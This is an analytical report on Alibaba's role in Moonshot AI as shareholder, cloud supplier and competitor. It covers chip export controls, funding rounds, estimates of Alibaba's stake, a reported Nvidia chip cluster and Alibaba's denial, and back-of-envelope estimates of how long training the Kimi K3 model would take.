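Alibaba could still buy Nvidia's A800 chips in August 2023, when the Financial Times reported that it, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 of them for delivery that year, at a cost of $1 billion. According to Malay Mail (2023), which relayed the report, the four companies had also bought $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. Like the H800, the A800 has slower links than the chip it is based on. The report does not divide the orders among the companies. As an illustration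 only, an equal split would give Alibaba about 25,000 A800s. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the numbers. *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) quotes its reply that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead.

In October 2023, the US ended unlicensed sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China. Deliveries planned for 2024 could no longer include them without a licence, and the ones Chinese companies already had became hard to replace. Alibaba had placed large orders for both, according to the story on Futu, and kept its Nvidia chips in data centres in China and south-east Asia.

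Alibaba's chips were losing value, which gave it a reason to sell time on them even though they were scarce and its own Qwen models could have used them. A person close to the company said that Alibaba wanted to make money from the chips before Nvidia released its next generation, which export controls would prevent Alibaba from buying. An industry veteran told KrASIA that the rent for a typical computing chip falls by about 80% over five years. At that rate, a chip that earns $3 an hour when new earns 60 cents an hour five years later, and it earns nothing while idle. By exchanging computing time for Moonshot shares, Alibaba swapped some of this falling income for an asset that could gain value.

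The rental market suggests that the shortage was narrower than the scientist's remark implies. By autumn 2024 China had too much computing capacity of some kinds. Builders had put up data centres before they had customers, traders had hoarded H100s that came in through Hong Kong and Singapore, and demand for training new models from scratch had weakened. Some data centres would rent out just a few chips for a few hours. But only a few companies could offer a developer 10,000 chips on one fast network. Credits could therefore be worth more than cash to a developer training big models early in 2024, while cash was probably better for a company that only needed to serve a chatbot, especially once rents had halved.

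Start-ups also had fewer other investors to turn to. In the previous wave of Chinese AI investment, which peaked between 2017 and 2019, many domestic venture funds and foreign investors such as Tiger Global and SoftBank had competed with China's internet companies for deals. Worsening US-China relations and a slump in Chinese venture capital then reduced that competition. One person with knowledge of the deals said this left start-ups with less power to negotiate the price of cloud services.

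Alibaba's credits are worth less if Moonshot is in a weak position to bargain over prices. If other companies charge $2 per chip-hour and Alibaba charges $2.50, credits of $380 million buy only what $304 million would buy elsewhere, although Moonshot gave up shares for the full $380 million. Moonshot did have some choice, because by May 2024 it was raising money at a $3 billion valuation. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI* (2024) named Tencent, which also has a large cloud business, among the new investors.

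### Stakes in Moonshot's competitors

Alibaba was also backing several of Moonshot's direct competitors. In 2023 it joined its rival Tencent in a round of more than $300 million for Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. Alibaba and Tencent also invested in Baichuan. A week after the news of the Moonshot deal, Zhang (2024) reported in *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets* that Alibaba was leading a round of at least $600 million for MiniMax at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion, though the terms could still change. Alibaba also took a stake in 01.AI. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Wu personally oversaw the investments in Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. A manager at one of the start-ups Alibaba backed compared Alibaba's stock to a fund that tracks Chinese AI.

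The newspaper said Alibaba generally used cloud credits to invest in these companies, but it gave the split between cash and credits only for Moonshot. If the others had similar deals, their spending would account for some of the fiscal 2025 jump in Alibaba's cloud revenue from companies it had invested in, and Moonshot's share of that jump would be smaller.

Alibaba could sell computing to AI developers without owning shares in them. Its chairman, Joseph Tsai, had already said that Alibaba Cloud hosted half of China's generative AI companies. Buying shares let Alibaba profit if one of them became very valuable, and the credits meant that part of each investment would be spent in its own data centres. Investing in five developers also meant that Alibaba did not depend on any one of them. The drawback for Moonshot was that its largest known supplier of capital and computing had a financial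 interest in four of its competitors.

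## 2025 to July 2026: Alibaba is shareholder, supplier and competitor at once

Moonshot's valuation rose slowly until December 2025, when it was $4.3 billion, then grew about eightfold to $35 billion by July 2026. Alibaba kept buying shares, but other investors bought far more, so Alibaba's percentage stake fell while its holding gained value. Over the same period, Moonshot ran up a large bill at Alibaba Cloud, and its Kimi models competed more strongly with Alibaba's Qwen models.

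### Moonshot's later funding rounds

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation after the round | Known investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | about $3.3 billion | Tencent, apparently Alibaba |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG Capital (lead, $150 million), Alibaba, Tencent, Wang Huiwen |
| Early 2026 | about $1.4 billion (calculated) | $4.8 billion, rising to $10 billion | Apparently Alibaba and Tencent |
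| May 2026 | $2 billion | over $20 billion | Meituan (lead, $200 million), China Mobile, CPE, Tsing Ventures |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Not reported |
| October 2026 | Not reported | about $50 billion | Not reported |

The $500 million round that valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion took place in December 2025. One version of Sacra's profile of Moonshot gives that date, but another gives January 2025. TechNode's *IDG leads $500M Series C for Moonshot AI, oversubscribed by Alibaba, Tencent* (2025) appeared on 31 December, and The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) traces the news to a story that the Chinese outlet LatePost published the same day. In the internal memo announcing the round, Yang Zhilin credited the K2 Thinking model, released only in November 2025, with a fourfold rise in overseas revenue from developers, according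 to Pandaily's *Kimi Raises $500M in Series C, Cash Reserves Exceed RMB 10 Billion*. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) also puts the May 2026 valuation at about seven times that of sixteen months earlier, which implies roughly $2.9 billion in January 2025, well short of $4.3 billion.

The December round left Moonshot with more than 10 billion yuan in cash, about $1.4 billion. Yang planned to spend the new money on chips and on training K3.

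The figures for early 2026 are the least certain. Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, cites a TechCrunch count of $3.9 billion raised in the six months to May. Subtracting December's $500 million and May's $2 billion leaves $1.4 billion raised between those rounds. Moonshot probably sold those shares at several prices, since *Moonshot AI Achieves $4.8 Billion Valuation Amid Growing Investor Interest* (Miller, 2026) puts the valuation at $4.8 billion in January, and TechCrunch reported $10 billion soon afterwards.

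Meituan's investment arm led the May round with $200 million, enough for only about 1% of the company at a $20 billion valuation, according to The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US20 bln valuation*. Yicai Global (2026) lists the other main investors, who include the state-owned carrier China Mobile but not Alibaba. Moonshot had not quite closed this round on 8 June, when Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported that it was already seeking up to $2 billion more. It ended up raising $3.5 billion in July, and by September it was selling shares at a $50 billion valuation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

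Information on Alibaba's purchases in the middle rounds comes from a July 2026 article by Tencent Tech, a news service of Alibaba's rival Tencent. Wallstreetcn republished the article as *76亿押注长鑫，阿里投资之变*. According to the article, Alibaba and Tencent both invested in three consecutive rounds. The last was a "C+" round, which would fall in early 2026.

### How much Alibaba still owns

The last figure Alibaba is known to have published for its stake in Moonshot is the 36% from 2024. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists only one significant investment at the end of March 2026, a 33% interest in the payments company Ant Group. Moonshot's absence does not mean that Alibaba had sold its shares.

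*阿里AI投资全纪录* (2026), published on 9 July by the Chinese financial news group Yicai, reports that Alibaba made seven investments in Moonshot between 2023 and 2026, totalling more than 8 billion yuan. Yicai put Alibaba's gain at more than 40 billion yuan, based on an unspecified valuation for Moonshot's latest round that was "circulating in the market".

The cost of Alibaba's stake plus the gain on it comes to about 48 billion yuan, or $7.2 billion at an assumed 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The percentage of Moonshot this represents depends on which valuation Yicai used.

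| Valuation of Moonshot | Stake that would be worth $7.2 billion |
|---|---|
| $20 billion (May round) | 36% |
| $30 billion (June talks) | 24% |
| $35 billion (July round) | 21% |

If the $20 billion reading were right, Alibaba's stake would have stayed at 36% since 2024, but Alibaba spent too little for that. It had invested $0.8 billion by March 2024, nearly 6 billion yuan at the time, which leaves a little over 2 billion yuan, or about $0.3 billion, for everything it bought later. Moonshot raised about $4.2 billion between mid-2024 and May 2026, and Alibaba would have had to put in 36% of that, about $1.5 billion, to keep its stake at 36%.

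The funding rounds allow a second estimate, which does not rely on Yicai's valuation:

stake after a round = stake before × (1 − amount raised ÷ valuation after the round)

If Alibaba had bought nothing after March 2024, its 36% stake would have shrunk to about 33% in mid-2024, 29% in December 2025, 25% in early 2026, 22% in May and 20% in July. The extra $0.3 billion of shares would add between two and six percentage points, depending on how early Alibaba bought them. That would put the stake at 22% to 26%, close to the 21% to 24% calculated from Yicai's figures at the two higher valuations.

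Alibaba therefore probably owned between a fifth and a quarter of Moonshot in July 2026. This inference assumes that all the money in each round bought new shares, and it ignores shares that Moonshot issued to its staff, which would lower the figure. Yicai's totals are also minimums, such as "more than 8 billion", so the actual sums could be larger.

Even so, Moonshot was Alibaba's most valuable bet on another company's language models. Yicai put its gain on Zhipu at about 14 billion yuan and on MiniMax at about 18 billion, which together come to less than its gain on Moonshot. (A memory chip maker, CXMT, was worth far more to Alibaba than all three.)

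Gains of this kind had become important to Alibaba's profits. Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports net income of 23.5 billion yuan, but only 86 million yuan excluding investment gains and several other items. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong that January, so they may account for much of the difference, but Alibaba did not break the gains down by company.

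### The supplier

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025) gives the sum as $53 billion. Alibaba said this was more than it had spent in those areas over the previous decade. In the year to March 2026 the group's capital spending was 126 billion yuan, according to Tencent Tech, or about a third of the plan. Alibaba's managers said in May 2026 that the company would spend more than the planned 380 billion yuan, according to DoNews' column *一把爆赚千亿，阿里投遍AI，能否再造阿里系* (31 July 2026).

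American and Chinese restrictions kept Alibaba from buying as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, so it also used T-Head's chips. By May 2026 it had installed more than 100,000 Zhenwu processors in its public cloud, where carmakers were prominent users. It is unclear whether Moonshot used any of these processors.

An unnamed source told Yicai that Moonshot spent more than $200 million on Alibaba Cloud in the first half of 2026. By comparison, MiniMax bought about $58 million of computing from all its suppliers in the first nine months of 2025. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, $200 million would cover about 23,000 of them for six months, or about 15,000 at $3 an hour. The 20,000 Hopper chips that Bloomberg reported three weeks later fall within that range, but this is weak support for the report because the real price is unknown and a cloud bill also covers storage, networking and other kinds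 of chips.

Moonshot was a substantial AI customer for Alibaba Cloud, but not an indispensable one. Alibaba earned 9 billion yuan from AI products in the March quarter. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) investor relations material* (2026) gives an annual rate of 49.5 billion yuan for the June quarter, or about 12.4 billion for the quarter itself. If all of Moonshot's spending counted as AI revenue, it made up about 6% of Alibaba's AI revenue for the half-year.

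Moonshot's sales could not have covered this bill, so investors' money made up the difference. Sacra estimates that Moonshot's annualised revenue reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Even at June's rate from January onwards, Moonshot would have taken in $150 million over the six months, and it also had salaries and other suppliers to pay.

Most of that money came from investors other than Alibaba. Moonshot raised $3.9 billion in the six months to May, while Alibaba seems to have put in only about $0.3 billion in more than two years. The spending was therefore much less circular than in 2024, when Moonshot could use Alibaba's credits for its computing. Credits may still have covered some of it. People familiar with Alibaba's investments in model developers told Tencent Tech that Alibaba provided part of the investment as computing, on condition that the developers used its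 cloud. They did not say which of the later purchases worked this way.

Alibaba also sells Kimi to its own customers. Its Model Studio platform, called Bailian in Chinese, lets businesses pay to use its own Qwen models or models from Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax without running the software themselves. The number of Model Studio customers grew eightfold in the year to March 2026. Offering several developers' models helps Alibaba compete with ByteDance. ByteDance's cloud handled 49.5% of large-model use on Chinese public clouds in 2025, compared with 27% for Alibaba's, according to IDC figures that Tencent Tech cites.

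The two companies have not published how they divide this revenue. Alibaba needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, even though it is an open-weight model. K3's licence requires one from any company that sells access to models once it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3. If Alibaba agreed to similar terms, it would keep at least 70 cents of each dollar that Model Studio customers spent on K3, before the cost of the chips.

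### The competitor

Alibaba keeps all the revenue when the same customer chooses Qwen. Qwen and Kimi models increasingly suit the same customers. Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba released in March 2026, improved mainly at writing software and carrying out long tasks as an agent, and it can take in up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot gave K3 the same capacity in July and also aimed it at programmers and office workers. By then Alibaba had released Qwen3.7-Max, which it built specifically for agents.

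Kimi and Qwen also compete for consumers. Alibaba launched its Qwen app in November 2025 and later built its shopping service, Taobao, into it. In the March quarter, Alibaba spent 17.3 billion yuan more cash than it brought in, which it attributed to spending on fast delivery, cloud infrastructure and attracting users to the Qwen app.

In March 2026 Alibaba put Qwen's researchers, Model Studio and the Qwen app into one division, Alibaba Token Hub. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, runs the division and reportedly also oversaw the original investment in Moonshot. He is responsible for Qwen's success and also has a say over Alibaba's shares in Moonshot and the cloud service that Moonshot rents.

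### The shortage of 19 July

On 19 July 2026, two days after K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. Requests had far exceeded Moonshot's projections and brought its clusters close to their limit, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). Moonshot planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as more computing capacity became available.

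In the meantime, Moonshot reserved its existing capacity for current subscribers. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) notes that the pause applied to consumers, and the announcement did not mention new business customers. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) links the shortage to both K3's popularity and its aggressive pricing. Low prices make such a shortage worse because they attract more use and bring in less money per request for renting chips.

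In the same week, Alibaba began offering a preview of its next model, Qwen3.8-Max. DoNews reports that customers could use it through Alibaba's prepaid token plans and through Qoder and QoderWork, its tools for programming and office work. People who could not subscribe to Kimi that week could try a new model from Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest shareholders.

This does not show that Alibaba kept chips from Moonshot. A preview may need few chips, and Alibaba may have reserved them weeks earlier. Moonshot said it had underestimated demand, so it may not have ordered enough capacity in time. It also did not name the owner of the clusters that were nearly full.

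The shortage held Moonshot back only briefly. Sacra estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to $1 billion in August, which would have been hard to achieve without more computing power.

### Whether to give Moonshot the chips

Alibaba's interests differ from Moonshot's. Suppose Alibaba rents a chip to Moonshot for $2 an hour, and Kimi's users pay $3 for the work the chip does in that hour. Alibaba receives the $2 and, if it owns 22% of Moonshot, has a claim to 22 cents of the remaining dollar, for a total of $2.22. If it runs Qwen on the chip instead, it keeps everything Qwen's users pay.

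Alibaba should therefore rent out the chip if Qwen would earn less than $2.22 with it. If Qwen would earn $2.50, Alibaba does better by keeping the chip, even though Kimi would earn $3 with it. Dilution of Alibaba's stake has lowered the $2.22 threshold, which would be $2.36 with a 36% stake.

Moonshot's high valuation changes the calculation in its favour. The $35 billion valuation was more than 100 times Moonshot's annualised revenue in June. If an extra dollar of yearly revenue added even $20 to Moonshot's value, Alibaba's stake would gain $4.40, far more than Alibaba could lose in Qwen sales. But Alibaba cannot turn this gain into cash until it can sell its shares, and the gain could disappear if investors lost enthusiasm. Qwen also benefits Alibaba beyond sales, because the chips used to train it improve a model that Alibaba can build into its shops, maps and office software, whereas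 Kimi's users remain Moonshot's customers.

Alibaba's reputation among other start-ups is another reason for it to supply Moonshot. Yicai reported that robotics companies backed by Alibaba were spending more than $100 million a year on its cloud by July 2026. If Alibaba left one of its investments short of chips to help Qwen, those companies would have reason to look for another supplier.

Alibaba's investment team says it no longer seeks strong control over the companies it backs and wants both sides to benefit. Yicai and Tencent Tech describe this policy in nearly identical words a week apart, and both give the same totals for Alibaba's AI investments, so the description probably came from Alibaba. Tencent Tech adds that Alibaba stays out of Moonshot's management and did not ask it to refuse money from competitors.

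Alibaba has let Tencent and Meituan invest in Moonshot without any reported objection, which is a change from its earlier behaviour. In 2014 Alibaba wanted Meituan to stop accepting Tencent's WeChat Pay and keep only Alipay, the payment service linked to Alibaba. Meituan's founder refused, and Alibaba sold its stake of about 7% over the next two years. With the food delivery company Ele.me, Alibaba went from a first investment to full ownership in two years. One investor told Tencent Tech that Alibaba had little choice about Moonshot's other investors, because good AI companies were scarce and investors had to compete for them.

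In its 2026 annual report, Alibaba also says that it sometimes starts with a minority stake and business cooperation, and may later increase the stake or buy the whole company. The passage does not mention Moonshot. By July, though, buying the Moonshot shares it did not already own would have cost Alibaba more than $25 billion.

A promise not to seek control covers votes and management, but Alibaba needs neither to decide how many chips Moonshot can rent from it. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, made a similar point about Microsoft and OpenAI. Alibaba's leverage depended on whether Moonshot could rent chips elsewhere. Tencent and China Mobile both run cloud services, and by May 2026 they were also Moonshot shareholders with their own reasons to want its business.

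## July and August 2026: the reported cluster, Alibaba's denial and what 20,000 chips could train

Bloomberg reported on 31 July 2026 that Alibaba provides Moonshot with computing from about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Four days earlier, Moonshot had released K3's parameters with a technical report that describes the model in detail but not the machines that trained it. People outside the two companies can't check the number directly, but they can work out how long that many chips would need to train a model like K3, and whether the cost fits what Moonshot reportedly paid Alibaba.

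### What Bloomberg reported

There is little dispute that Alibaba rents Nvidia chips to Moonshot. According to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*, Alibaba confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot. The Next Web wrote only that Alibaba did not deny the arrangement. The figure of 20,000 chips comes only from Bloomberg, whose report Reuters could not confirm.

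It is also unclear whether the chips form one cluster. The Next Web calls them a cluster, but the Reuters story, as republished by the radio station WDEZ, mentions only roughly 20,000 chips available to Moonshot. If the chips are spread across several data centres, they could serve users just as well but would be hard to use together for one training run.

Reuters' description of the chips as a key portion of the computing behind the Kimi models would be accurate even if Moonshot used them mostly to answer users' questions. Even The Next Web, which tied them to K3's training, calls them only a substantial portion of Moonshot's total capacity. If so, Moonshot had other chips and could have done some of K3's training on those. The US government alleges that Moonshot also bought newer Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia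 Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

Bloomberg also reported that Alibaba expects the companies it backs to use its cloud, which is the best supported part of the story. Moonshot could spend its 2024 credits only there, and people familiar with Alibaba's later investments described a similar condition to Tencent Tech. But no report mentions a contract clause that stops Moonshot from also renting elsewhere.

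The last claim is that some people inside Alibaba were disappointed that a rival team with access to similar resources had built a better model than Qwen. If the resources were similar, Alibaba did not leave its own researchers short of chips to supply Moonshot. Within days of K3's release, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026), a guide to K3's training by Tencent Tech. So Alibaba had enough chips to train a model nearly as large as K3 while renting capacity to Moonshot, although a model's total size is a poor guide to how much computing its training took.

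### Alibaba's denial

In an email to Reuters, an Alibaba spokesperson called "the alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us" groundless. Taken literally, the statement does not rule out an agreement for 20,000 H800s, H100s or H20s, or a mixture. Alibaba declined to tell Bloomberg which chips it did provide.

| Chip | Does the denial cover it? | How Alibaba could have come by 20,000 | Known link to Moonshot |
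|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Yes | Hard to explain in mainland China before August 2026; easier abroad | Bloomberg's sources; a test in K3's launch post |
| H800 | No | Lawful purchases before October 2023 | Moonshot trained K2 on H800s |
| H100 | No | Probably only abroad or through unofficial channels | None reported |
| H20 | No | Lawful purchases from early 2024 to April 2025 | Moonshot ran several K3 tests on H20s |

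The H800 fits the known history best. InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on a cluster of H800s, with eight chips and two terabytes of memory per server. The Financial Times story on Futu recounts that Alibaba had placed large orders for the same chip before the US ended sales. Nothing shows that the K2 cluster was Alibaba's, or that Alibaba has as many as 20,000 H800s.

But Bloomberg, as quoted by Asia Tech Review, cited "multiple people close to Moonshot" who identified the chips as H200s. These could be engineers who used the machines or people who knew of the deal through finance or procurement. An engineer would be unlikely to mistake an H800 for an H200, which has about three-quarters more memory, but someone in finance or procurement might.

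Moonshot's own account of its hardware gives weak clues. In the 16 July version of its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot named "NVIDIA H200" and another vendor's chips as the hardware for its test of tuning chip code. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (Lü, 2026) repeated the detail on 28 July. In a 17 August copy of the post on a sister site (Kimi, 2026), the same sentence has "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs" instead.

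Moonshot may have made the wording vaguer after the Bloomberg story, to avoid embarrassing Alibaba or drawing attention from officials in Washington and Beijing. Or the two sites may have carried different texts from the start. Even the original wording does not contradict Alibaba's denial, since Moonshot could have rented the few chips it needed from anyone.

According to the footnotes to the August copy, Moonshot ran the PostTrainBench test on H20s instead of the H100s used in the official setup, and recalibrated the chip-related tasks in another test, SWE Marathon, to suit the H20. Lü adds that Moonshot also used H20s to measure the speed of FlashKDA, software that K3 depends on. Moonshot therefore had access to H20s, and perhaps had no H100s to spare for these tests. The footnotes do not identify the owner of the H20s.

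The words "supply" and "from us" in Alibaba's sentence leave slightly more room for a narrow reading. The Next Web points out that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes obtained access to restricted chips that foreign firms own overseas, then rented that capacity to customers in China. An intermediary in such a deal could argue that it did not supply the chips because it never owned them. That reading is strained, and most people would take the spokesperson to mean that Moonshot gets no H200s through Alibaba by any route.

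Alibaba's refusal to name the chips is harder to interpret. If they were H800s that it bought lawfully in 2023, saying so would apparently have settled the matter and done it little harm. But cloud companies seldom disclose what equipment a particular customer uses, and Alibaba had just seen how much attention a single chip name could attract. It was also one of the ten companies with American approval to buy H200s, and it could lose that approval if officials found an unlicensed stock. Alibaba therefore had good reason to deny the claim firmly whether or not it was true, which limits the denial's value as evidence.

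Neither company appears to have said anything more about the 20,000 chips by early December. Moonshot's latest statement on its hardware concerns a different deal. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Moonshot disputed documents about a rental of 32 servers.

### Terms that remain unknown

Nobody has published the agreement, and most of what would show how far Moonshot depends on it is missing:

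- Which Hopper chips it covers. An H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the other three.
- Where the chips are. In mainland China the main question is how they got there. Abroad, since 19 November, it is whether Moonshot's use of them needs an American licence.
- What Moonshot pays, and whether any of it still comes from credits that Alibaba issued in exchange for shares.
- How long the agreement runs. With a short contract, Moonshot would soon have to renegotiate with a supplier whose own models it had just beaten.
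- Whether it is exclusive, and whether Alibaba may take chips back when Qwen needs them.
- Which training runs used the chips, if any did.

The length of the contract and whether Alibaba can withdraw the chips matter more than the chip model. Moonshot would be in a stronger position with 20,000 H800s on a three-year contract that gave Alibaba no right to withdraw them than with 20,000 H200s on a three-month contract.

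### How Moonshot built K3

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. A component called the router picks 16 of K3's 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token, according to K3's model card on Hugging Face. Nearly 4% of the parameters are active, even though the router picks fewer than 2% of the experts, because the active parameters also include those two experts and the parts of the network that handle attention.

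The active count is the most important input to any estimate of training time, and an outsider has checked it. Rots (2026), in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, rebuilt the architecture in code from the published description and counted 104.1 billion active parameters, against Moonshot's 104.2 billion. (This confirms the arithmetic of the design. Rots did not train a model of that size.)

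Much of K3's design aims to reduce the computation needed for long texts. In standard attention, a model compares each token with every token before it, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. The summary loses detail, so the other 24 layers still compare each token with all earlier ones. A second change, Attention Residuals, lets later layers directly use the output of much earlier ones.

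Other changes keep the chips busy. The 896 experts are spread over many chips, and chips that hold less popular experts finish early and wait for those that hold popular ones. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, explains two remedies. Moonshot sets the router using the distribution of its scores, so that each expert gets a similar share of the tokens. It also keeps a few duplicate experts in reserve and proves that these are enough to give every chip an equal load.

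Moonshot puts the combined gain at about 2.5 times K2's "overall scaling efficiency". This means, roughly, that K2's methods would need 2.5 times as much computation to produce a model as good as K3. It does not mean that K3 trains 2.5 times faster on a given amount of text. Processing each token takes more than three times as much computation as in K2, which has 32 billion active parameters. To verify Moonshot's figure, other developers would have to train models with both sets of methods.

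Moonshot did not give the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the total chip-hours. In a guide published the day before the Bloomberg story, Wallstreetcn guessed that Moonshot had about as much computing power as DeepSeek, with several thousand Hopper-class chips and no large installation of Nvidia's newest linked systems.

K3's size does not show whether that guess or Bloomberg's number is more accurate. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 5.56 terabytes, which would fit on about 70 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Training requires several times more memory to store intermediate results and track each parameter's adjustments, but the guide estimates that about a thousand chips would be enough to train K3. Adding more would mainly shorten the training time.

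### How long the main training run would take

The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token needs a token count, which has to be an assumption. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*. For the next version it continued from K2 with about 15 trillion more, as the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes, which makes roughly 30 trillion in all. K3 has a different architecture, so Moonshot presumably could not start from the older model's parameters and had to go through the text again. With 30 trillion tokens:

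operations = 6 × 104.2 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵

This is about six times as much as K2 needed. The other assumption is utilisation. *Dion3* used 40% for K2 Thinking, and 35% allows for the extra traffic between chips in a larger model with more experts:

days = 1.9 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 31

The H100, H800 and H200 have the same peak speed, so the chip that Alibaba denied supplying would have trained K3 only a little faster than the H800s it could have bought lawfully. If the H800's slower links reduced utilisation to 30%, for example, the run would lengthen to 37 days. With H20s, at 148 trillion operations per second, the same run would take about 210 days.

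The table changes the assumptions one at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumptions | H100, H800 or H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion tokens, 35% utilisation, 20,000 chips | 31 days | 210 days |
| 15.5 trillion tokens, as for K2 | 16 days | 108 days |
| 50 trillion tokens, K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters | 52 days | 349 days |
| 20% utilisation | 55 days | 367 days |
| 10,000 chips | 63 days | 419 days |
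| 5,000 chips | 125 days | 838 days |
| 50 trillion tokens, 20% utilisation and 10,000 chips | 183 days | 1,222 days |

In his memo at the end of December 2025, Yang Zhilin was still planning to spend new money on training K3, and Moonshot launched the model in mid-July 2026. If the main run began after the memo, it and the later stages of training had to fit into about 28 weeks.

For the three faster chips, nearly every row is consistent with K3's release date. Even 5,000 of them would have finished training in about four months, which agrees with the guess of several thousand. The release date is therefore evidence that 20,000 chips would have been plenty, but not that Moonshot had that many.

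A 210-day run on H20s would not have fitted in the time available. But 35% utilisation may be too low for the H20, whose memory and links are fast relative to its arithmetic speed, so it spends less of its time waiting for data. At 60% utilisation the run would take 122 days, which is just about possible. If the 20,000 chips were all H20s, Moonshot more likely used them mainly to serve users and trained K3 largely on other chips.

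### What the estimate leaves out

A month of computing covers one successful pass through the training text. Before that, Moonshot had to test its changes to attention, routing and the training procedure on smaller models, and some attempts presumably failed. The research group Epoch AI has measured how much such work adds to the cost at MiniMax and Z.ai by comparing their published spending on computing with the cost of the final training runs for models they released a quarter later. It allows for that delay because developers pay for most of the research months before a model appears. Moonshot has not published accounts that would allow the same calculation.

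The main run would also have taken somewhat more computation than the formula gives. The formula's six operations per parameter exclude the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small for short texts and grows with length. Moonshot trained K3 in four stages, on texts of up to 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and finally a million tokens. To save memory, its software also discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later, and the formula leaves out this repeated work.

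The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to put limits on. Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which a model is trained or tested, during training and evaluation.

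The number of sandboxes is not enough to estimate the compute used, which also depends on how many tokens the model generated in each. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. At 50,000 tokens per sandbox, 20,000 of the faster chips would need about six days if they reached 10% utilisation while generating and 35% while training, and if Moonshot trained on each token once. At 500,000 tokens per sandbox, they would need about two months, nearly twice as long as the main run. Either token count is conceivable for a model that Moonshot designed for long tasks.

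Moonshot also needs chips to serve its users. It recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more closely linked chips, so 20,000 chips would hold about 310 copies of the model in groups of 64. When the company stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July, it said it was using all its existing computing to serve current ones, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？*. If it meant that literally, any chips it had used to train K3 were running models for users by the time Bloomberg's story appeared. That would explain why one account connects the chips with K3's training and another with the Kimi models in general.

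### Checking the number against the cloud bill

Yicai's source put Moonshot's spending at Alibaba Cloud in the first half of 2026 at more than $200 million. If all of it went on 20,000 chips that ran day and night, the price per chip-hour was:

$200 million ÷ (20,000 chips × 4,380 hours) ≈ $2.28

The price implied by the two leaks is close to what such chips rent for. In August 2026 GMI Cloud, which rents out chips in American data centres, advertised H100s at $2.00 an hour and H200s at $2.60. The implied price is almost exactly midway between the two. Yicai's figure appeared first, so nobody can have adjusted it to match Bloomberg's.

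The match would be impressive if the calculation had less freedom in it. Small changes to its assumptions move the price a long way:

| Change | Implied price per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.28 |
| A fifth of the bill paid for storage, networking and other services | $1.83 |
| Moonshot spent $250 million in all | $2.85 |
| The chips became available only on 1 April | $4.57 |

Several of these could be true together, and their errors could cancel out. The comparison with GMI Cloud is also rough, because it uses an American list price and Moonshot is a large customer in China, where chips are scarcer. Alibaba might have given Moonshot a discount because it had invested in the company, or charged it more because Moonshot had few alternatives.

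The price is some evidence against a cluster made up entirely of H20s. At $2.28 an hour per H20, Moonshot would have paid about $15 for as much arithmetic as an H100 does in an hour. A customer might accept that for serving users, where the H20's fast memory matters most, but would probably not accept it for training.

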